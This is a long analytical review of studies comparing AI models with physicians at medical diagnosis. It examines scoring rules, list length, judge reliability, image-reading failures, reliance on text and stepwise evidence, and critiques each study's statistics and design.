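| 30 vignettes of common complaints | 2 | 83 / 98 | 53 / 93 | 64 / 95 |
| 104 eye cases | 3 | 76 / 65 | 60 / 61 | 78 / 93 |
| 40 cases of rare inflammatory disease | 1 | 48 / 75 | 25 / 48 | 53 / 63 |
| 150 brain tumors | 5 | 94 / 82 | 73 / 69 | 78 / 85 |
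| 25 cases of uveitis (inflammation inside the eye) | 5 | 72 / 90 | 64 / 86 | 89 / 96 |
| 82 internal medicine cases (Bard) | 5 | 56 / 83 | 40 / 65 | 72 / 78 |
| 40 emergency patients | 3 | 63 / 69 | 40 / 47 | 63 / 68 |
| 106 bone and muscle cases | 2 | 58 / 63 | 43 / 47 | 74 / 75 |
| 52 complex internal medicine cases (GPT-4) | 3 | 83 / 75 | 60 / 50 | 72 / 67 |

Clinicians had a higher selection rate than models in nine of the ten studies. The simple averages are 82% for clinicians and 70% for models. Without the first two studies, which have the largest differences and very few cases, the averages are 78% and 72%. The radiologist's perfect score in the first study is also suspicious, and may mean that the reference answers came from radiologists' own reports.

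This supports the view that 2023 models were somewhat worse than clinicians at choosing the right diagnosis from a list. It is weak evidence about newer models, since o1-preview's selection rate on NEJM cases was already well above AMIE's. Some of the studies may have asked for the final diagnosis separately, in which case their figures aren't strictly selection rates.

Comparing the gaps in points would have given a different impression in three of the nine studies where clinicians chose better (rare inflammatory disease, Bard, and bones and muscles). Clinicians had the wider gap in those three because they had listed more right diagnoses.

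### List length

Physicians usually write short lists, which makes the gap between listing the right diagnosis and choosing it look small. The specialists in Mao's study averaged 2.67 diagnoses per case, while GPT-4's score counts its first ten diagnoses. GPT-4's gap was 22 points wider than the specialists'.

Counting only GPT-4's first three diagnoses lowers its coverage from 67% to 51% and its gap from 29 points to 13. That is 6 points wider than the specialists' gap, so list length explains almost three-quarters of the original difference between the two gaps. GPT-4's selection rate rises from 56% to 74%, still below the specialists' 85%. But its first three diagnoses included the right disease in only 38 cases, so the 11-point difference in selection rate could be due to chance.

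The length of the list can also reverse a result. In the second table, a model chose better than the physicians in only one study. There, GPT-4 leads 72% to 67% when ten entries count, but trails 74% to 75% when only five count.

By contrast, cutting AMIE's lists to the physicians' length barely changed its coverage. So there is no standard correction for list length, and researchers have to measure the effect on each study's own lists.

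### The matching rule

A looser scoring rule can change which reader scores higher. Nkansah and colleagues scored each reader's first diagnosis in two ways. The strict score required the designated diagnosis, while the loose score also accepted any condition on the case's reference list of reasonable alternatives. Both scores ignore the rest of the reader's list, so neither measures coverage.

| Reader | Strict | Loose |
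|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 70.7% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 66.7% | 78.7% |
| Eight physicians | 57.0% | 85.0% |

All four models beat the physicians under the strict rule, but only two did under the loose one. When the physicians' first choice was wrong, it was a reasonable alternative about two-thirds of the time, compared with a little over a third for GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini. A study that applied the loose rule to lists and the strict rule to final choices would therefore create a wider gap between list and final-choice scores for these physicians than for those two models.

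The strict results are the most recent evidence on choosing the right diagnosis, and they favor the models by 10 to 22 points. They deserve some caution because the raters knew whether each answer came from a physician or a model. The study's protocol called for top-3 accuracy, which would have given something close to a selection rate, but the scoring sheets recorded the loose match instead.

The cutoff on a rating scale matters just as much. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, raters scored 158 physician diagnoses from 1 to 5. Physicians were right in 92.4% of cases if a score of 3 or higher counts as correct, and in 59.5% if only a 4 or 5 does. That 33-point difference is larger than all but one of the gaps between listing and choosing in the first table.

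### Supplied options and familiar cases

*MEDSYN* took its wrong answer options from a model's list and then made the questions harder. Models did far better on an older set of questions from the same journal, the NEJM's online picture quiz. Sheng and Shen gave three models 272 cases from the quiz, with both the image and the text. Claude 3.7 scored 89.0%, GPT-4o 88.6% and Doubao, a Chinese model, 71.0%. The answer most of the site's readers had voted for was right in 46.7% of cases.

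The wrong options could explain part of the reversal, but the studies also differ in other ways. Two physicians with decades of experience are a stronger comparison group than the people who answer an online quiz. The quiz cases also date back to 2009 and their answers are public, so the models may have learned some of them. In the study by Agbareia and colleagues, GPT-4o scored only 70% on 20 newer NEJM cases. That sample is small, but the result is a reason to be cautious about the 89% figure.

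A model that has memorized a case will probably both list the right diagnosis and put it first. This pushes its selection rate toward 100% and would tend to hide the gap between listing the diagnosis and choosing it. The AMIE study shows no sign of this. AMIE's selection rate was 64% on the small set of cases with no detected overlap with its training text, compared with 49% overall. The unaided physicians' rate on the same small set was 40%.

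### Which physicians, and with what tools

The comparison groups in Shan's review range from triage nurses and radiology residents to specialists with over 30 years' experience. Of the 28 studies that report the number of clinicians, 17 had three or fewer, including three that had only one. Three large studies supplied about half of all the clinicians.

A sole clinician can also be working outside their specialty, like the internist in the study of rare inflammatory disease. In 18 of the 30 studies, the clinicians didn't know the study's purpose until it was over. In the other 12, they may have tried harder, or less hard, because they knew they were being compared with a model.

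Clinicians were more accurate in 20 of the 30 studies and models in ten. (The review's text gives the 20 as 33.7%, but it is two-thirds.) In some studies the difference was a percentage point or less. Shan and colleagues rated 20 of the studies at high risk of bias, mainly because they used cases whose diagnosis was already known. Because the groups varied so much, the tally is weak evidence of how a model compares with a typical physician.

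Even specialists' accuracy varies a lot between departments of the same hospital. In Mao's study, physicians listed the right disease in 27% of the kidney cases, while GPT-4 did so in 80%. In neurology, the physicians were slightly ahead, with 58% to GPT-4's 53%. The physicians' average therefore depends heavily on which departments the researchers included.

In most of these studies, physicians also worked without the reference works they normally use. Nkansah's physicians had no outside resources and each worked through 30 consultations in a single session of about six hours, or 12 minutes per patient. A search engine raised the selection rate of the internists in the AMIE study from 47% to 55%, which would put them ahead of AMIE. Outside help raised the coverage of Mao's specialists by four points but left their selection rate at 85%. Working without these resources therefore lowers physicians'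 coverage and may or may not lower their selection rate.

### How reliable the judges are

Studies increasingly use another model to judge whether a list contains the right diagnosis. *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients* (Sarvari and Al-fagih, 2025) used a model judge to compare 21 models on 1,000 hospital admissions, which produced more answers than most physicians would agree to read.

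The most detailed test of a judge is now an old one. For *Evaluating ChatGPT-4’s Accuracy in Identifying Final Diagnoses Within Differential Diagnoses* (2024), Takanobu Hirosawa and colleagues had GPT-4 check 1,176 lists that three models had written for 392 published cases. GPT-4 saw the list and the final diagnosis but not the case. Its 82% agreement with physicians sounds respectable, but the errors nearly all went in one direction:

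| | GPT-4 found the diagnosis | GPT-4 didn't find it |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians found it | 636 | 189 |
| Physicians didn't find it | 21 | 330 |

Physicians put coverage at 70% and GPT-4 put it at 56%, because GPT-4 rejected 23% of the lists that physicians had accepted and accepted only 6% of those they had rejected. A judge can therefore agree with physicians on four lists out of five and still lower a coverage score by 14 points.

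Studies often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

GPT-4 and the physicians agreed on 82% of the lists. Their rates of yes answers would produce 52% agreement by chance, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.63. Two physicians judging the same lists had a kappa of 0.75.

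Kappa was lowest, at 0.47, for the lists that GPT-4 wrote itself. Kappa falls when nearly every list is right, because chance agreement is then high. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, which appears to use the same lists, reports that physicians found the right diagnosis on 86.7% of GPT-4's. A judge with exactly the overall error rates, 23% and 6%, would have a kappa of about 0.44 on those lists, so the low kappa isn't evidence that a model is a poor judge of its own work.

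Newer judges may be better, but there is little evidence that they are. GPT-4.1, which scored o3's lists, agreed with physicians only slightly more often (86%). In the AMIE study, Google's Med-PaLM 2 judged single diagnoses instead of whole lists. Its kappa with the human raters was 0.63, the same as GPT-4's. *MEDSYN* doesn't report how often GPT-5's scores matched physicians'.

That matters particularly for *MEDSYN*, where GPT-5 scored the lists but the multiple-choice questions needed no judge. Any error in judging the lists therefore changes the gap by the same amount. When readers choose from their own lists, the same judge scores both the list and the first entry, so a strict judge lowers both and the selection rate changes little. The physicians' typed lists in *MEDSYN* may also be terser than a model's and harder to match. If GPT-5 wrongly rejected one in ten of the physicians' correct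 lists, their true coverage would be 86% and their gap 14 points instead of 5.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair study would give physicians and a model the same cases and evidence, including the images if the model can read them. The cases should be unpublished, or at least newer than the model's training data. Physicians should work in their own specialty with the tools they normally use.

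Every reader would write a ranked list of exactly five diagnoses, with the first entry as the final choice. All lists would then be the same length, and readers would have no supplied options to guess from or argue about. Software would put the lists into a common format, and physicians who didn't know the source of each list would score every entry by the same rule. If a model did the scoring instead, physicians would need to check a sample of its decisions for each group of readers.

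The analysis should be paired, comparing readers only on cases where both listed the right diagnosis. Otherwise, a reader who lists the right diagnosis more often can get an unfairly low selection rate, because that reader will usually have listed it in some harder cases. In the paired analysis, the informative cases are those where only one reader ranked the right diagnosis first.

If the two readers differ in this way on 40% to 50% of the cases where both listed the right diagnosis, a study needs about 300 to 400 of those shared cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in choosing. If both readers list the right diagnosis in 40% of all cases, the study needs 750 to 1,000 cases in total. The AMIE study had 302, and an unaided physician listed the right diagnosis in about 100 of them, so it was too small to detect a 10-point difference reliably.

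It would also need dozens of physicians, with several reading each case, so that the result doesn't depend on who volunteered. In Nkansah's study, the company's system beat one physician by 7 points and another by 47, partly because they had different cases. Recruiting on this scale is possible. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) analyzed more than 40,000 human and machine diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases, according to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*.

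An added step could completely separate listing the right diagnosis from choosing it. After writing their own lists, physicians could rank the model's list for some cases and the model could rank theirs, with the order shuffled first. Both would then be choosing among the same diagnoses for the same patient, so differences between their own lists would not affect the comparison.

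## How models misread images and lean on text

In *MEDSYN*, the two physicians picked the right diagnosis from four options more often than any model did, and misread images seem to explain much of the difference. When given expert-written findings instead of the images, GPT-5.2 and o3 scored slightly higher than the physicians had.

The researchers also argue that models rely too heavily on the patient's history. Their direct evidence for this comes from three small open models. Other studies suggest that the most capable models of their time mostly ignore irrelevant text but tend to follow a written report when an X-ray contradicts it.

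### Written findings in place of images

The published case discussions describe what specialists saw in each image. GPT-5 extracted these descriptions, along with the figure captions, and condensed them into one summary per type of evidence. Nine models then answered the same English questions using the summaries instead of the images. These are the results for seven of them:

| Model | With images | With written findings | Gain |
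|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 64.07% | 75.38% | 11.31 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.45% | 75.13% | 14.68 points |
| Qwen3-VL (32B) | 49.87% | 65.58% | 15.71 points |
| InternVL3 (78B) | 44.72% | 63.82% | 19.10 points |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision (7B) | 38.69% | 52.26% | 13.57 points |
| Lingshu (7B) | 36.93% | 54.27% | 17.34 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 33.92% | 50.50% | 16.58 points |

With the written findings, GPT-5.2 gained more than the 11.7 points by which it had trailed the physicians' 72.11%. The questions, options and histories stayed the same, which suggests that GPT-5.2 had been failing to extract information from the images. Some of those images were tables of laboratory results, so part of the gain may come from reading numbers more reliably.

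GPT-5.2 outscored the physicians, but the comparison was unfair because GPT-5.2 received a specialist's reading of the images, while the physicians had to read them themselves. The physicians would probably have done better with the same help. GPT-5.2's lead was also only about 12 questions, which could easily be chance.

As with the Eurorad case reports, the written findings may hint at the diagnosis. GPT-5 summarized them using a prompt that allowed any interpretation stated in the source and had no instruction to remove diagnoses. A pathologist's description can come very close to naming the disease. Better image reading alone might therefore raise GPT-5.2's score by less than 14.7 points.

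Even with the written findings, GPT-5.2 and o3 got about a quarter of the questions wrong. GPT-5.2's error rate fell from 40% to 25%. That removed more than a third of its errors, and the rest must have other causes. The paper reports this experiment only for the four-option questions. Written findings might also have raised coverage, so we can't tell how much of the gap between listing and choosing would remain.

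### Removing the patient's history

The next experiment used only Qwen2.5-VL and two medical models built on it, Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-Vision. The researchers removed the text describing the history and physical examination and kept the images:

| Model | Full evidence | History removed | History replaced with random text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu | 36.93% | 43.97% | 41.71% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | 38.69% | 42.21% | 39.70% |
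| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.92% | 34.42% | 34.67% |

All three models answered more questions correctly with less information, Lingshu by 28, HuatuoGPT-Vision by 14 and Qwen2.5-VL by two. Lingshu's gain of 7.04 points is probably real, but Qwen2.5-VL's is too small to show a real improvement.

Removing the history also shortens the input, which might by itself help a model. To check this, the researchers replaced the history with the same number of random tokens, the pieces of text a model processes. If length were the whole problem, the gain from removing the history should have disappeared. Lingshu kept about two-thirds of the gain, so the content of the history seems to have misled it. HuatuoGPT-Vision kept less than a third, or about four questions, which is weak evidence that length wasn't the whole problem for that model.

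The researchers then measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each token. Relative attention per token compares one section of the input with the average:

relative attention = share of attention on the section × (all tokens / tokens in the section).

If 800 of 1,000 tokens come from images and receive 40% of the attention, their relative attention is 0.4 × 1,000/800 = 0.5, or half the average per token. In all three models, text tokens received more relative attention than image tokens. The difference narrowed when the text was random, mainly because image tokens then received more attention in the models' later layers.

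This fits the idea that a coherent history leads the model to rely less on the images, but it isn't strong evidence. Much of a scan shows nothing unusual, so even a model that reads scans well could give the average image token little attention.

The result also depends on how the researchers built the questions. They required every wrong option to be plausible for the patient, so the history may help little in choosing among the four options, even though it would help a physician list the possible diagnoses. The experiment doesn't justify withholding a patient's history from a model.

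### Evidence Sensitivity

The researchers wanted to know whether a piece of evidence affects a model equally as an image and as text. Their measure, Evidence Sensitivity, works like this:

1. Give the model all the evidence and record the probability it assigns to each of the four options.
2. Remove one type of evidence, such as the CT scans, and record the probabilities again.
3. Measure how far the probabilities moved.
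4. Do this once with the evidence as images and once as written findings, and compare the two distances.

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *P* and *Q* are the two sets of probabilities and *M* is their average, then

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*),

where each sum runs over the four options. It is 0 when the two sets are identical and 1 when they have no option in common.

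Take the six-month-old boy with intestinal bleeding, and suppose that a model has no preference among the four diagnoses without his ultrasound. These numbers are invented:

| Evidence | Duplication cyst | Each of the other three | Evidence Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ultrasound | 25% | 25% | – |
| Ultrasound as written findings | 70% | 10% | 0.15 |
| Ultrasound as an image | 40% | 20% | 0.02 |

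The written findings affect the model's output about eight times as much as the image does, although both come from the same ultrasound. If the model read the image as well as the specialist did, the two effects should be about equal.

To summarize the mismatch over many cases, the researchers add up the squared differences between the image and text values, then divide by the sum of the squared text values. A model unaffected by images would score exactly 1. Qwen2.5-VL averaged 0.98, Lingshu 0.95 and HuatuoGPT-Vision 0.93.

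In many cases only the text version shifted the answer, and in many others only the image did. Both patterns raise the score, so these scores, though they look terrible, don't mean that the models ignored the images. Microscope slides showed the greatest imbalance, shifting the answer less than the pathologist's description did in more than 70% of cases.

Evidence Sensitivity also doesn't show whether the evidence moved the model toward the right diagnosis. If the ultrasound findings had wrongly raised the probability of Meckel diverticulum to 70%, the value would still be 0.15.

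The researchers report that a smaller mismatch goes with higher accuracy, but the finding is based on three models, two of which are retrained versions of the third. If mismatch and accuracy were unrelated, three models would still fall in this order one time in six. The order also depends on the X-ray results, where HuatuoGPT-Vision, the most accurate model, had a much smaller mismatch than the others (0.94, against 1.23 and 1.25). Without X-rays, Lingshu has the smallest average mismatch (0.90), and HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL both average 0.93.

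### A new prompt and more training

Because microscope slides had too little influence, the researchers told the models to treat pathology images as the gold standard and give them priority. Accuracy rose by 1.51 percentage points for Lingshu (six questions), 0.75 for Qwen2.5-VL (three) and 0.25 for HuatuoGPT-Vision (one). The mismatch on microscopy shrank in all three models, but it shrank least in Lingshu, which gained the most accuracy, so it is doubtful that the smaller mismatch caused the gains.

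They also retrained Qwen2.5-VL on 3,000 examples. A general set of medical images raised its accuracy by 0.75 points, and a set in which half the images were microscope slides raised it by 1.51. The difference between the two gains is three questions, though the paper describes the second as double the first.

The same microscopy-heavy set raised Lingshu's accuracy by 3.77 points, the largest gain from any of these fixes. The researchers don't report training Lingshu on the general set, so we don't know whether the slides caused the gain. Written findings had raised accuracy by about 17 points for both Qwen2.5-VL and Lingshu. The best fix produced about a tenth of that gain for Qwen2.5-VL and a fifth for Lingshu.

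### Right answers without the image

Frontier models can answer many image questions without the image. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions from the medical journals *NEJM* and *JAMA*. Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the *NEJM* questions and only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the *JAMA* questions.

Many of these questions include a patient history, so some of those answers could be sensible inferences from it. The researchers therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 still got 37.7% right from the text alone, compared with 20% for guessing. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its text-only score fell to 20%. GPT-5 had probably been using familiar combinations of options,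 or had seen some of the questions in training.

GPT-5 scored 66.3% on the 175 questions when it had the images, almost 29 points higher than without them. A model that can guess some answers without an image can still use the image when it has one.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four frontier models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on six benchmarks, three of them medical. Without images, the models kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy. This somewhat overstates the problem, because random guessing also gets some questions right. On four-option questions, guessing would get 25% right, which is 38% of the score of a model that normally gets 65% right.

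The models often didn't mention that an image was missing, and instead described one in detail and reasoned from that description. When Gemini 3 Pro was asked to diagnose scans, skin photographs and other images that didn't exist, it named a disease more often than it called the image normal or gave no diagnosis. If a patient's photograph failed to upload, a model could still diagnose melanoma.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the practice questions of a chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out test questions, it beat the frontier models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Because this model had no access to the X-rays, its score is better evidence of a flawed benchmark than of flawed models. *MedQA-MM* (2026) identifies some of the clues that let models answer correctly without the images. For example, removing differences in length between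 the answer options lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on the affected questions.

*MEDSYN* used adversarial refinement to try to remove such clues. But that method comes from *MicroVQA*, one of the benchmarks on which the frontier models did well without images. *MEDSYN* reports no test with all the images removed, so the models it tested may also have drawn some of their right answers from the text.

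A correct diagnosis doesn't show that the model saw the abnormality. In *DrVD-Bench* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnosed 52% and 71% of CT cases correctly. They scored 19% and 16%, worse than guessing, on a separate task that tested whether they could detect that the researchers had digitally erased a lesion.

### When the text contradicts the image

Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, asked eight models whether 1,000 chest X-rays were normal or abnormal. Each X-ray came with a written report. The researchers then swapped in either a report or an X-ray from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, and scored the answers against the original diagnosis:

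| Evidence | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Matching X-ray and report | 83% | 83% |
| Report only | 83% | 83% |
| X-ray only | 67% | 68% |
| Right report, wrong X-ray | 82% | 82% |
| Right X-ray, wrong report | 18% | 17% |

If GPT-5 had relied on the X-ray when the report was wrong, it would have scored about 67%. It scored 18%, so it must have followed the report nearly every time. (The paper also reports that about 62% of GPT-5's right answers changed, but for its score to fall from 83% to 18%, at least 78% of them must have changed.) Prompting the models to prioritize the image made no meaningful difference.

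Trusting the report is sometimes reasonable, because it normally contains a radiologist's reading and GPT-5 was more accurate with the report alone than with the X-ray alone. No physicians took this test, and some might also have deferred to the report. But a model that defers to the report can't catch a radiologist's mistake or a report filed under the wrong patient.

Irrelevant text lowered the frontier models' accuracy much less. Adding five earlier reports, mostly about other parts of the body, lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 86% to 84% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 86% to 85%. LLaVA 1.5, an older open model with 7 billion parameters, fell from 79% to 66%. The small drops in the frontier models are a reason to doubt that removing the history would help them as it helped Lingshu, although a report on another part of the body is easier to ignore than the history of the current illness.

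Gu and colleagues took 40 NEJM questions, kept the text, and replaced each image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% on the original questions to 51.7% on the altered ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers see this as a failure to combine images and text. But the models appear to have followed the new image about half the time, whereas a model that ignored the images would have kept choosing its original answers. The researchers acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder to read.

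Older models often missed even obvious mismatches between a patient's history and the image. *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) paired the histories of 203 orthopedic patients with images of the wrong body part, such as a knee injury with a shoulder MRI, and asked models for a diagnosis. Claude 3.5 Sonnet pointed out the mismatch in 35.0% of cases, GPT-4o in 8.8% and the small open model Qwen2-VL in 1.0%. These models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current models perform.

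### Open models on chest X-rays

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in eight systems whose weights anyone can download. Most of their 2,548 yes-or-no questions asked whether an X-ray showed a particular finding. The researchers kept the question but replaced the X-ray with one from another patient, for which the correct answer was the opposite.

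The table shows how many of each system's right answers changed after the swap. It also gives balanced accuracy, the average of the scores on "yes" and "no" cases, for questions that need the image. Guessing or always giving the same answer scores 50%.

| System | Right answers that changed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that sees only the image | 59.5% | 66.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6% | 63.4% |
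| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4% | 61.0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0% | 48.9% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 50.0% |
| MedGemma-27B, text only | 0% | 53.0% |

LLaVA-Med, a medical model, said "yes" to every question it answered. When the X-ray was replaced, Mistral changed its answers almost as often if the new one had the same label as if it had a different one, so it wasn't responding to the finding. On the full set of questions, both models scored lower than the text-only model.

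Gemma, MedGemma and Qwen3-VL did use the X-ray but kept about half of their right answers after the swap. Misreading the images, rather than relying on text, could explain much of this, because the image-only classifier had no text and still kept 40% of its right answers.

The researchers also covered the part of the X-ray that showed the finding. On 100 X-rays with a marked finding, this changed between 21% and 28% of those three models' right answers. It changed 38% of one radiologist's right answers and only 13% of another's, probably because the rest of the image often gave enough clues. On these X-rays and 100 others without the finding, the two radiologists were still much more accurate, at 86% and 82%, than the models, at 50% to 73%.

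Model size alone doesn't explain which models used the image, since Mistral was the largest system and MedGemma-1.5-4B the smallest of the language models. But the study included no proprietary frontier model. GPT-5 scored 67% from the X-ray alone in Restrepo and colleagues' study, which suggests that frontier models get information from chest X-rays, though not much.

### A finding the model encodes but denies

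*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) tested two of the three small models in *MEDSYN*'s experiments, Qwen2.5-VL and HuatuoGPT-Vision. When asked whether each of 864 chest X-rays showed a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung with air around it), both models answered "no" every time, although half of the X-rays did. Lingshu, built on the same base model, detected 67% of the cases.

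The two models often gave fluent explanations, describing what a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) would look like and then answering that none was present. They also missed all 432 cases in a second dataset, where radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax, including the 144 largest. Higher resolution didn't help, and Qwen2.5-VL never answered "yes" to any of four versions of the prompt.

Kale and Bajwa used a linear probe to test whether the models had encoded the finding. A linear probe is a simple classifier, trained here to predict the right answer from a model's internal state just before the model responds. They scored the probe by how often it would rank a random X-ray with a pneumothorax above a random one without. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect probe would score 1.

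On the second dataset, the probe scored 0.72 for Qwen2.5-VL, 0.75 for HuatuoGPT-Vision and 0.85 for Lingshu. The first two models therefore carried some information about the pneumothorax that their answers did not reflect. A model in this situation can leave a diagnosis off its list even though it has partly detected the evidence for it.

The signal was also weaker than in Lingshu, so suppression, as Kale and Bajwa describe it, is only part of the explanation. On the first dataset, the scores were 0.55 and 0.61, and some of that may have come from chest drains, which show that a patient has already been treated for a pneumothorax. A probe also shows only that information is present, not that the model could use it.

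A version of Qwen2.5-VL ten times larger found only 19 of the 432 cases in the first dataset, so the problem isn't limited to the smallest models. It may not occur in frontier models, which the study didn't test. Outside researchers can't probe a proprietary model without access to its internal states, but they could easily spot one that always answers "no" by asking it about one finding at a time, using equal numbers of X-rays with and without that finding.

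## How models weigh evidence as it arrives, and what improves the choice

GPT-5.2 got about a quarter of *MEDSYN*'s questions wrong even when written findings replaced the images. A model that has all the findings still has to decide how much weight to give each one.

When researchers reveal a case in stages, models list the right diagnosis much more often as they receive more evidence. It is less clear whether they also get better at ranking it. Longer reasoning has the strongest evidence for improving the choice itself, at least in some models. Most other methods seem to help by getting the right diagnosis onto more lists, and one would have made the choice much worse.

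### Why choosing is harder than listing

A condition can go on a differential if it fits the findings. To choose, a reader also needs to know how likely each condition is compared with the others. That depends on how common each one was to begin with and how strongly each finding favors one over another. Bayes' theorem combines the two:

odds after a result = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the result in a patient with one condition divided by the chance of seeing it in a patient with the other.

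Take the 58-year-old man with chest pain, and suppose that a physician has narrowed the list to a heart attack and aortic dissection. His repeat troponin test comes back normal. These numbers are invented:

| Diagnosis | Before the test | Chance of a normal result | Product | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 80% | 5% | 0.04 | 21% |
| Aortic dissection | 20% | 75% | 0.15 | 79% |

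The odds of a heart attack rather than dissection start at 4 to 1. The test result has a likelihood ratio of 5/75, or 1/15, so the odds fall to 4 to 15 and dissection moves into first place. The list contains the same two conditions before and after the test, so coverage doesn't change.

A reader can adjust the odds in the right direction and still choose the wrong diagnosis. If the odds start at 4 to 1 for heart attack over dissection, someone who thinks a normal result is only three times as likely with dissection will end up at 4 to 3 and keep heart attack first. Overreacting can also lead to the wrong choice. If the result were only three times as likely with dissection, a reader who treated it as fifteen times as likely would wrongly put dissection first. Had the odds started at 20 to 1, heart attack would stay first even if the result were fifteen times as likely with dissection.

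Models sometimes give too little weight to how rare a condition is. *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* (Dinc, Bardak and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient whose muscle tissue had broken down after cocaine use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet diagnosed this correctly, but o1 and o3-mini suggested that cocaine had cut off the blood supply to the spinal cord. Muscle breakdown can damage the kidneys, so either condition can explain why a patient stops passing urine. Both could reasonably go on the list, but the spinal complication is much rarer.

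### Coverage and rank as a case unfolds

Buckley and colleagues built CPC-Bench, a benchmark of NEJM conference cases that includes a test of how models respond to new evidence. They divided 377 cases into events, such as the months a patient spent at home before admission. After each of up to five events, the model wrote a new list of ten diagnoses.

| Model | Coverage after the first event | Rise by the fifth event | Improvement in average rank |
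|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 27% | 28 points | 0.30 places |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 15 points | 0.48 places |

By the fifth event, o3 listed the right diagnosis about twice as often, but the diagnosis's average position on the list hardly changed. (An earlier version of the paper put o3's rise at 29 points.) This does not necessarily mean that o3 uses new evidence to think of diagnoses but not to rank them.

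The averages don't justify that conclusion, because they cover different cases at each stage. A diagnosis has a rank only if the model has listed it. The cases with a rank after the first event are the ones o3 could diagnose from very little information, and the later averages add harder ones. Here is an invented example with 100 cases:

| Cases | Number | Average rank after the first event | Average rank after the fifth |
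|---|---|---|---|
| Listed from the start | 27 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Listed later | 28 | – | 3.4 |
| All listed cases | 27, then 55 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

The right diagnosis moves up a full place on average in cases where the model listed it from the start, yet the overall average rank improves by only 0.3. Newly added cases could explain the difference. GPT-4o's results fit this explanation, since it added fewer new cases than o3 and its average rank improved more. But GPT-4o also had the worse average rank at every event, so it had more room to improve.

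Average rank is a poor measure of how well a model chooses the right diagnosis from its list. Moving the right diagnosis from ninth to eighth counts as much as moving it from second to first, but only the move to first changes the final diagnosis. Tracking top-1 accuracy in the cases where o3 listed the right diagnosis from the start would be a much better test.

The stages also seem to leave out a lot of evidence. The cases had 8.1 events on average, and o3's coverage was about 55% after five events, compared with 84% with the full case presentation. The findings that distinguish close alternatives may often come after the fifth event.

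In another task, Buckley and colleagues removed normal findings that a physician would have had to look for, such as the absence of swollen lymph nodes. The models' top-1 accuracy fell by only 2–3% on average. In the chest pain example, though, a normal result determined the diagnosis. The abnormal findings in NEJM cases may usually be enough to reach the diagnosis, or models may make little use of normal ones. We can't tell which without physicians' results on the same task.

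### Better final answers from new ideas

Dinc and colleagues tested 22 models on 104 complex cases in three stages. The best model's main diagnosis was right in 42.2% of cases from the history and examination, 55.9% after basic tests, and 83.3% after advanced tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the last stage, listed the right diagnosis in its differential in 91.2% of cases at that stage, so it rarely listed the right diagnosis without choosing it.

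These scores are generous because a different disease in the same category counted as correct if it had the same underlying mechanism, and because the advanced tests included biopsies, which often establish the diagnosis. As in the PrIME-LLM study, choosing the diagnosis looks easy once decisive results are available.

Dinc and colleagues also asked several models for ranked lists of diagnoses on 50 of the complex cases. Accuracy was significantly higher at every stage when the right diagnosis could appear anywhere in the first five entries instead of only in first place. Counting ten entries didn't significantly improve it further. When a model listed the right diagnosis but didn't rank it first, it usually ranked it fairly near the top.

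A smaller study makes it possible to see where the improvement between stages comes from. Wang, Yang and Guo (2026), in *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, gave four models the patient's history and asked for three possible diagnoses in order. The models then received the examination and test results and gave a final diagnosis. Half of the 56 patients had relapsing polychondritis, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks cartilage. These are the numbers of right diagnoses in those 28 cases:

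| Model | On the list of three | First on the list | Final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao 1.5 | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 9 | 20 |
| Leftdoctor GPT 3.5 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 5 | 3 | 7 |

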